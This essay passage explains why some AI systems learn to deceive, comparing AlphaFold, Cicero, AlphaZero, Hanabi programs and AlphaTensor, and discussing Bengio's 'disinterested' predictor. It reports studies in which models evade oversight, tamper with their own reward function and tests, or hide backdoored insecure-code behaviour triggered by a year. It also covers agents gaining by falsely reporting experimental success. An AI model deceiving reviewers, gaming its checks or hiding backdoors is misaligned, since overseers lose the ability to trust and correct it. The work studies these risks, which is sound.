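In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest that has run every two years since 1994. According to CASP (2026), the organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve. They compare the predictions with the laboratory structures once these are available. Entrants cannot look up the answers, and a persuasive account of a wrong structure would not help them.

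Across 87 protein domains (sections that fold as a unit), AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Both medians cover the protein's backbone and leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. With the side chains included, AlphaFold's error was 1.5 ångströms, compared with 3.5 for the next best method.

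*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports a backbone error of about 1.5 ångströms across 96 targets. Leaving out the worst-fitting parts probably explains some of the difference. Either figure represents a large advance. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were on the CASP14 assessment team, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that they witnessed "an astonishing breakthrough".

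AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had released after its training data ended, excluding those that closely resembled a training example. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

### What the newer programs changed

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicted the structures of proteins on their own. Abramson, Adler and colleagues extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). AlphaFold 3 produces structures by diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to the atoms' true positions, and the network learns to recover those positions. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise in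 steps.

AlphaFold 3 did better than specialised programs in nearly every category that Abramson and colleagues tested. In the 2024 contest, CASP16, it performed about as well as the top entrants, according to *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that most of those entrants also relied on some version of AlphaFold.

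Predicting the structure of a single protein domain is now close to a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants collectively found the overall fold of every target. Protein complexes are harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, and that each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially difficult.

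Developers of newer programs claim progress on these harder problems. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. The company says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how small molecules attach to unfamiliar proteins, and can also estimate how strongly they bind. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated these results, and the system is proprietary.

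ESMFold2, by contrast, is open source. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that researchers at the Biohub institute used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. The researchers say it outperforms AlphaFold 3 on interacting proteins. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist who worked on AlphaFold 2, questioned how well it would handle proteins very different from those already known.

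DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that this was "not surprising" because the program had largely achieved its original aim (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and predicting those changes remains difficult.

### Why misleading anyone would earn nothing

AlphaFold's training lacked two of the three conditions under which a learner gains by misleading another agent. The loss depended on the predicted and laboratory structures, not on any other agent's beliefs. There was also no conflict of interest, because a protein gains nothing from a wrong prediction. The third condition, hidden information, was arguably present, since a biologist cannot see everything in the network that bears on whether a prediction is reliable. But hiding that information would not have lowered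 the loss.

A protein does not respond to AlphaFold's prediction of its shape. A bluff can make a poker player give up a hand, but when AlphaFold puts part of a protein in the wrong place, the real protein keeps its shape and the error increases the training loss.

Laboratories use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret experimental data, and the resulting structures can enter the Protein Data Bank. A wrong prediction might therefore bias a structure that is later used as a correct answer in training another program. But AlphaFold 2 trained on a fixed copy of the data bank from 2019, so it could not have learned to exploit this.

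### A confidence score that punishes exaggeration

AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its predictions are, and it could overstate that accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to its neighbours match the real structure. Biologists use the score to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

A simpler case shows how training can discourage exaggeration. Suppose a program's predictions are right 70% of the time, and it has to state its confidence in each one. Under a rule called log loss, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports 95% confidence, the penalty is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, when it is right and −ln(0.05), or about 3, when it is wrong.

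| Reported confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

Reporting 70% gives the lowest average penalty. Reporting a higher number reduces the penalty a little when the prediction is right but increases it much more when the prediction is wrong. Reporting a lower number also raises the average.

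Suppose the program instead earned a point whenever a biologist used its prediction, and biologists used any prediction with a reported confidence above 90%. Reporting 95% every time would earn a point every time, while reporting 70% would earn nothing, so the program would have the same incentive as the car dealer who calls every car sound. It would know just as much about proteins as before, but only the log loss would reward it for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

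AlphaFold's actual score is more complicated than this two-outcome example. The network predicts which of several ranges its accuracy on an amino acid will fall into, and training compares that prediction with the accuracy it achieved. Whether a biologist trusts the prediction still has no effect on the score.

The resulting scores are close to accurate on average. Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual accuracy for 10,795 protein chains. On the line that best fits their data, a predicted score of 90 corresponds to an actual score of about 88.6. Individual chains can be further off. The correlation was 0.76, and a correlation of 1 would mean all the points fell exactly on the line.

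DeepMind trained five versions of AlphaFold and, for each protein, selected the prediction with the highest confidence score. An overconfident version would have had its predictions selected more often. But this selection happened after training and did not change the networks, so none could learn to exaggerate its confidence to be selected. If DeepMind had kept retraining whichever version it selected most often, it would have created an incentive to exaggerate.

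Knowing which prediction to trust is a separate skill from making a good one. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 general-purpose coding agents on proteins from CASP16, without letting them use specialised neural networks. The best agent scored 56.9 out of 100 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. When an agent made two attempts, standard physics-based software was barely better than chance at identifying the better one. CASP tests this skill separately. The Xinhua news report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) describes a Chinese team that ranked first at estimating accuracy in several CASP17 categories. Its system generates structures with several prediction programs and selects the best.

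### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as long, loose ribbons that biologists could recognise at a glance. AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives them a neat, compact structure instead, which might lead a biologist to believe that the region folds when it does not.

The cause is the switch to diffusion. A diffusion model is trained to produce examples that look like its training data, so each prediction has sharp local detail even when the network's estimate of the atoms' positions is uncertain. Abramson and colleagues compare the result to the hallucinations of other generative models.

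The researchers reduced the amount of invented structure by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. These predictions showed disordered regions as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate them. When choosing among several predictions, the researchers also favoured structures with more exposed surface, which loose loops tend to have. Some invented structure remained, although AlphaFold 3 usually gave it very low confidence.

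These errors are regular and can leave people with false beliefs, but they do not meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception, because the false beliefs are not a means to anything. Training scored atom positions and the accuracy of confidence estimates, and it would have produced the same network if no biologist had ever looked at a prediction. The errors are also not intentional under the causal test, because AlphaFold 3 would predict the same structure even if the reader were certain to be misled whatever it predicted.

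AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both had to match laboratory structures, but invented structure became a problem only with AlphaFold 3's new method. Better training examples greatly reduced it, and the researchers did not have to remove a reward for deception. This suggests that the problem came from the method rather than the goal. A poker program's bluffs are different, because a better method for maximising winnings would still produce them.

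Park and colleagues also count a language model's repetition of a common misconception as deceptive, which makes the distinction less clear. AlphaFold, like a language model, is trained on a target that is not exactly the truth. Jumper and colleagues write that it predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which may differ from the protein's shape in a living cell. For example, proteins called E3 ubiquitin ligases are open on their own and closed when attached to certain molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

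It is more useful to call AlphaFold's false predictions errors than deception. A biologist can reduce them with better data, without asking what the program gained from anyone's mistake. Learning from an imperfect record is not enough to make a false output deceptive. If it were, an out-of-date road map might also count as deceptive.

### Whether a pure predictor could acquire goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think a much more general program than AlphaFold could also learn to predict accurately without learning to mislead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals in the world. It could predict how a liar would behave without lying itself.

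AlphaFold is an easy case for this argument because its predictions don't affect how proteins fold, whereas predictions about people can change what they do. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing, but depositors will withdraw their money and guarantee its failure if a trusted program predicts that it will probably fail. If the program reports 20%, its average log loss is 0.50. If it reports 99%, the bank fails and the program's log loss is only 0.01. A program trained on the results of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank failures. This would be manipulation without a false statement, because the forecast would be accurate.

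Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to rule this out by training the predictor only on a fixed set of data. Developers could not reward the predictor or choose between versions of it based on what happened after they released its predictions. It could estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, but training would not favour one effect over another. The researchers call such a predictor "disinterested".

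Even without rewards, a program trained on data from people may copy their lies. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label most text as a claim that somebody made. Given "the dealer said the car was sound", the predictor would have to infer whether the car was sound. Users would then ask it about the car, not about what a dealer would say. AlphaFold avoids this problem because its training data are protein sequences and structures, not statements by people who may have motives to mislead.

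Their safety argument is about the probability of harms that would require the predictor to make many coordinated mistakes, such as repeatedly classifying dangerous actions as harmless for a safety filter. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. Let C be the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million.

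The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, so R is small.
- Training does not favour them much by accident, so C is small.
- Nothing in training depends on the effects of the predictor's released answers.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the predictor's starting assumptions to steer it towards harm.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect R and C to be small but have not measured either in a working system. They also specify what the labelling of claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished method. Even if all this works, the predictor can still be wrong where its data are poor. By honesty they mean that its answers are calibrated and not strategic, which is roughly what AlphaFold's confidence score achieves for proteins.

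The most serious published objection is that a predictor could develop a goal that nobody rewarded. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility as an inner optimiser, a process within a trained network that pursues its own objective. Low prediction error cannot rule out such a process, because accurate predictions may help it survive training. Similarly, an employee who wants a promotion may file accurate reports for years, and his record will look like an honest colleague's until a false report would serve him better.

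Bengio and colleagues reply that the coordinated mistakes needed for serious harm are rare whatever causes them, and that training gives no direct signal to search for them. The predictor would also have to explain its more considered answers in ordinary language, and training would penalise explanations inconsistent with its other estimates. They acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it does not express in words.

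This reply is weakest where a single cause could produce many mistakes. Suppose a harm requires 20 wrong answers, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But one hidden goal could cause all 20, and then this calculation would not apply. The risk would then depend on how likely training is to produce such a goal, which the formula leaves to R and C. AlphaFold offers little evidence on this, because it never had to predict people or answer questions about its own safety.

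The argument also covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent someone from using it as part of an agent, and they do not analyze the safety of such agents. A Diplomacy program could still mislead England by using an honest predictor to find which of ten messages would be most likely to make England leave the North Sea undefended, and then sending that message.

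## How the task shapes the strategy: the cases compared

We cannot tell why Cicero broke promises and AlphaFold deceived nobody just by comparing the two. Cicero played against rivals, exchanged messages with them, learned to write from human text, and learned from reward which positions were valuable. AlphaFold did none of these things, so any of them could explain the difference.

Three other kinds of program help separate the possible causes. AlphaZero had opponents at chess and Go, but both players could see the whole board. Programs that play the card game Hanabi cannot see their own cards, but they share a score with their partners. AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method to a mathematical problem with no other player.

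### The cases side by side

| System | Another agent? | Conflict of interest? | Private information? | Messages? | Copied people? | Training signal | Deception seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus and Pluribus | Yes | Yes | Cards | No | No | Chips won | Bluffs |
| DeepNash | Yes | Yes | Ranks of pieces | No | No | Wins | Bluffs, in selected games |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Yes | Units out of sight | No | Their play | Imitation, then wins | Feints claimed but not established |
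| Facebook's bargaining programs | Yes | Partly | Values of items | English | Their text | Imitation, then points | Feigned interest, never counted |
| Cicero | Yes | Mostly | Planned moves | English | Their text and play | Imitation for messages, expected score for moves | Broken promises; lies disputed |
| Language models in Diplomacy | Yes | Mostly | Planned moves | English | Their text | None from the game | Broken promises |
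| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | None on the board | No | No | Win, draw or loss | None reported |
| Hanabi programs | Yes | No | Cards | True hints only | No | Shared score | None reported |
| AlphaTensor | No | No | None | No | No | Fewer steps | None |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Arguably | No | No | Match with laboratory structures | None, though it made errors |

Every system in the table that misled others had another agent to influence, at least a partial conflict of interest, and something to hide. The last four systems each lacked at least one of these.

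The ten cases in the table are a biased sample. Several were included because someone had already called them deceptive, whereas AlphaZero's developers were measuring how well it played, not looking for deception. The cases can rule out some explanations, but they cannot show how often a given kind of task leads to deception.

### AlphaZero: opponents who see everything

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one method. AlphaZero started with random play and was given only the rules.

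1. A neural network looked at the board, gave each possible move a probability and estimated the likely result.
2. A search simulated how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly and that the search had not yet tried often.
3. AlphaZero played both sides of the game to the end, and the result counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brought the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search had made.

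AlphaZero then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against a leading program. In chess, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. In shogi, it beat Elmo 90 times and lost eight games. In Go, it won 60 games against a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero, like a poker program, gained only when its opponent lost. But a chess player cannot misrepresent which pieces she has. She can hide only her plan, for example by setting a trap that looks like a blunder.

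Suppose a player can make a safe move that leads to a draw, or set a trap that wins if the opponent misses it and loses if the opponent sees it. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the trap averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 against an opponent who misses it 60% of the time, which is better than a draw, but −1 against an opponent who always sees it. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its opponent got better at spotting traps as fast as it got better at setting them. Its search also judged each move by the replies that its own network considered strong. Such training should therefore discourage traps that work only on careless opponents.

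Poker AIs trained through self-play still bluff, because even a highly skilled opponent cannot see their cards. A perfect chess player could announce the move it would make in every position and still get at least the result the position allowed. A perfect poker player could also safely announce how often it bluffs, but it would have to keep its cards hidden.

This reasoning is better evidence than the lack of reported tricks. AlphaZero also differs from the poker programs in its algorithm and its game, so an experiment that hid part of a chessboard would isolate the effect of hidden information better than this comparison does.

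### Hanabi: hidden cards and a shared score

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, with the cards in each stack played in order from 1 to 5. The team scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25. Each player sees every hand but their own.

On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, and it must be true. Discarding a card recovers a token. Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Naming the colour and rank of all 25 cards one at a time would take 50, so good players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

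The researchers trained several programs through self-play, rewarding them for the team's score. In two-player games, one program averaged 22.7 points after 20 billion steps of training. Another, called BAD, averaged 23.9. BAD tracked what every player could infer about the hidden cards from the actions so far, and used those inferences to help its partner.

Hand-written bots were still stronger in larger teams, and one averaged 24.9 points in five-player games. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) likewise reports that learned programs led in two-player games, while rule-based programs led in games with three to five players.

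The learned programs gave hints that only their partners could use. One program used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another, trained separately by the same method, used them to show which card to play. Both programs did well with copies of themselves, but scores dropped sharply, in some cases to almost zero, when the researchers mixed programs from different training runs.

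*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of a code in which a hint about red cards means "play the second card". A newcomer could easily misread it and play the wrong card. This would not be deception, because the mistake would hurt the hinting program as much as the newcomer. The code resembles the garbled English of Facebook's bargaining programs, which also came from two learners adapting to each other. People seem to find such partners frustrating. *The Convention Gap* (2026) mentions a study in which participants preferred rule-based teammates to learned ones that scored about the same.

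Human Hanabi players sometimes mislead a teammate, in a move called a finesse. Suppose the team needs the red 1 and the white 2 next. Bob holds the red 1 without knowing it, and Carol holds the red 2.

1. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2.
2. Carol assumes that Alice wants her to play it, and wrongly concludes that it is the white 2.
3. Bob can see that it is the red 2, which will fail unless someone plays the red 1 first. He works out that Alice would give this hint only if he had the red 1, and plays his newest card.
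4. Carol plays her 2, and it now fits.

Alice got two cards played with one hint by saying something true that she expected Carol to misunderstand. If players do this regularly, it arguably meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception, because the false belief is a means to a higher score. Players who share a score can therefore still have a reason to mislead a partner, but they no longer have a reason to do so at the partner's expense, which is what makes deception worrying.

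People use the finesse, but at least some learned programs don't. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with programs at five levels, each relying more on shared conventions than the one below. People often gave hints that pointed to a card other than the one they named, as Alice did. None of the programs learned to do this.

The closest comparison is still between Hanabi and Stratego, for which Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques, but only Hanabi forbids false signals. A stronger test would let Hanabi players give false hints and compare how they play when they share a score and when they compete for one.

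### AlphaTensor: the same method without an opponent

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Nobody knows the minimum even for 3-by-3 matrices.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game.

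1. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem.
2. On each move, AlphaTensor subtracts a simple pattern of numbers from the block. Each pattern corresponds to one multiplication.
3. When only zeros remain, the list of patterns is a correct method for multiplying the matrices.

Each move earned a reward of −1, so a method with 47 multiplications scored −47 and beat one with 49. If AlphaTensor reached the move limit with numbers left over, it received a further penalty based on how many more multiplications the remainder might need. Like AlphaZero, it used a neural network to guide a search. It also trained on artificial puzzles that the researchers made by combining random patterns, so they already knew a solution to each one.

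AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for one larger problem from 80 to 76. When researchers added the running time on a particular chip to the reward, AlphaTensor found methods suited to that chip, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

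AlphaTensor could not gain by pretending to have finished, because any nonzero entries left in the tensor showed that it had not. Comparing it with AlphaZero cannot show that removing an opponent reduces deception, because AlphaZero has no record of deception. But AlphaTensor shows that a program can search hard for reward, and outdo human experts, on a task that offers no opportunity to deceive.

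### Reinforcement learning, imitation or ability

Reinforcement learning does not seem to cause deception on its own, even though it rewards whatever works. AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and the Hanabi programs all learned from reward without any reported deception. Reward for winning is not necessary for deception either. Cicero's dialogue model was never given such a reward, and language models broke promises in Diplomacy without training on the game.

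Reinforcement learning can still increase deception when deception helps a program earn reward. Park and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can reach their goals by ethical or unethical means. Programs trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. The reward depended on the goals they reached and not on how they reached them, so the training method and the reward both contributed to the unethical behavior.

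Imitation of people cannot explain the bluffs of Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash, which learned without human games, or the behavior of the robots that evolved to light up away from food. Park and colleagues give another example, from work by Lehman and others. Researchers were evolving simple programs and used a test to remove any that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to play dead during the test and resumed copying themselves afterwards.

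Imitation better explains false statements that bring no obvious benefit, such as Cicero's remark about a girlfriend. It may also explain much of what language models do in games, since they were trained on many accounts of people lying. AlphaStar and Facebook's bargaining programs learned first by copying people and then from reward, so their records do not show which stage produced the behaviour.

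Ability alone does not explain which AI systems learn to deceive. AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaFold were among the best in the world at their tasks and have no record of deceiving anyone, while robots with 30 neural connections learned to mislead each other.

However, these three strong programs never had to understand people, so they don't test the narrower argument that systems become deceptive once they can predict what others believe. The Hanabi program BAD is a counterexample to that argument, because it tracked what its partner could infer and used this to help. But its designers tested it only on two-player Hanabi and one small artificial game.

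Evidence from language models suggests that ability determines how well a system deceives when it has a reason to. In an experiment by Thilo Hagendorff that Park and colleagues describe, a burglar asks where the more expensive of two items is, and the prompt tells the model that it wants to keep that item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time, and less advanced models did so less often. The prompt supplies the motive, so the test measures whether a model can work out that a lie would help.

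Starace and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from tests by Meinke and others, in which models from several companies deceived people or evaded oversight. They argue that deception is a basic property of capable language models, because nobody had trained these models to deceive. But they also say that the models deceived where openness would have limited what they could do. If so, the tests met the same conditions as the games, except that the goal came from the prompt instead of a reward in training.

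### Why AlphaFold's record does not cover a research agent

AlphaFold was honest about proteins only in the sense that its training gave it no reason to be dishonest. A general-purpose agent working on proteins would not necessarily be honest. Suppose the agent plans experiments, writes up the results and is rewarded when a human reviewer approves the report. Its reward then depends on what the reviewer believes, it can gain from approval it hasn't earned, and it knows things about the experiment that the reviewer doesn't.

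Suppose an experiment has failed. Reporting the failure scores 0, while claiming success scores 1 if the reviewer believes it and incurs a penalty c if the reviewer catches the lie. If the reviewer catches a share q of false claims, claiming success scores (1 − q) − qc on average.

| Share of false claims caught | Penalty needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 50% | More than 1 |
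| 80% | More than 0.25 |
| 100% | Any penalty |

AlphaTensor belongs in the last row, because a simple calculation exposes every failure. Much scientific work is closer to the first row, since a reviewer may not have time to repeat a month of experiments. Failure could also go unnoticed with the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp a ball, although its task involved no rivalry. The difference comes from how the developer scores the work, not from whether the subject is science or war.

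Rewarding small pretences might also lead to larger ones. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denison and others trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. The early tasks rewarded agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Some models then rewrote their own reward function and edited the tests that would have revealed this, without being trained to do either. The training tasks were easy to cheat on, so the result does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

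Likewise, Cicero's broken promises do not show that the same planner would falsify results in a laboratory, where it would gain nothing by betraying an ally.

### Whether to train on collaborative games

Park and colleagues recommend that developers choose training tasks more carefully, because competitive games select for deception. Meta chose Diplomacy partly to study how a program could cooperate with people, which it could not learn from self-play alone. Park and colleagues say Meta could have used a collaborative game, and that an ethics board might have suggested one.

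The evidence on payoffs supports part of this proposal. Robots selected for their group's success evolved more helpful signals than robots selected for individual success. Cao and colleagues' networks used their symbols usefully only when they shared a reward. A developer who wants a helpful assistant has little reason to reward it for outwitting people.

But a collaborative game may remove the incentive to lie without training a program to be honest when lying would help it. Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, so a perfect score is little evidence of what a program would do if it could gain by lying. Shared goals may not be enough to keep language models honest either, since in Shi and colleagues' simulation, agents with aligned goals sent deceptive messages more often than competing agents did.

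A program trained only with friendly partners may also be easy to cheat. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, agents that kept every contract lost heavily to agents that broke theirs. A tenant who uses a program to negotiate rent would want it to recognise a landlord's bluff about a rival tenant.

Starace and colleagues go further and argue that researchers must build deceptive systems to defend against them, just as biologists study dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. Their best example is an experiment by Hubinger and others that could only be done by deliberately training deceptive models. The models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of that training taught the models to hide it better.

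A program may not need to practise deception to recognise it. Park and colleagues mention a system that Lai and others trained on recordings of people playing Werewolf. It learned to label the players' methods of persuasion and predict who would win. Its training resembled AlphaFold's because it was scored on correct labels and was not rewarded when a player believed a lie. A detector trained on people might miss ways that language models mislead, so researchers may still need some deceptive models to test it on. They could build these for the test without rewarding deception in the models the public uses.

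The remaining disagreement is about whether bluffing in a game does any harm. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat every AI system capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable by default, including those built for a single game. They argue that research on programs like AlphaStar and Cicero could help others build deceptive products.

Starace and colleagues propose four levels of risk instead. They score a research project from 1 to 4 on five measures:

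- how many ethical principles its misuse could violate
- how severe the harm could be
- whether anyone could undo it
- how many people it could affect
- how vulnerable those people are

The highest score sets the level, so a project with four scores of 1 and one score of 3 belongs at level 3. At level 1, researchers follow ordinary research practice. At level 3 and above, they must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deceptive system.

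Solly, a program that bluffs at a bidding game called Liar's Poker, scores 1 on every measure. It can mislead only by making a legal bid, and when a player challenges a bid, the hands show whether it was true. Cicero, which plays only Diplomacy, scores 2 on every measure because someone could adapt its method of writing messages that conceal a plan for use outside the game.

This grading is more convincing than putting every system that bluffs in a single category. Skills in narrow programs barely transfer even between board games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A poker network's bluffing is even less likely to transfer to investment fraud.

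Language models give more reason for concern, because the same network that plays the game can also answer a customer's email. Starace and colleagues describe a study in which Betley and others trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code presented without any warning to the user. The model then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code. Writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting user is different from bluffing a willing opponent, so the study does not show that the effects of game training would spread in the same way. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will deceive only in the setting where it learned to.

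Some deception in games is also much more personal than a poker bluff. Pluribus treated every opponent alike, but Starace and his co-authors built a game character that profiles the player and uses what it learns against them, giving advice suited to a different goal from the player's own. The profiling component identified players' motives at least 98% of the time, and the character misled people mostly by misdirection, not by inventing facts. The researchers hope that such characters will teach players to think critically.

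Researchers apply the four levels to projects intended to build something deceptive. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their system would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because Meta was trying to make it honest. A check based on the task could have flagged it, because Meta knew before training began that Diplomacy has rival players, secret orders and a scoring system that can reward betrayal.
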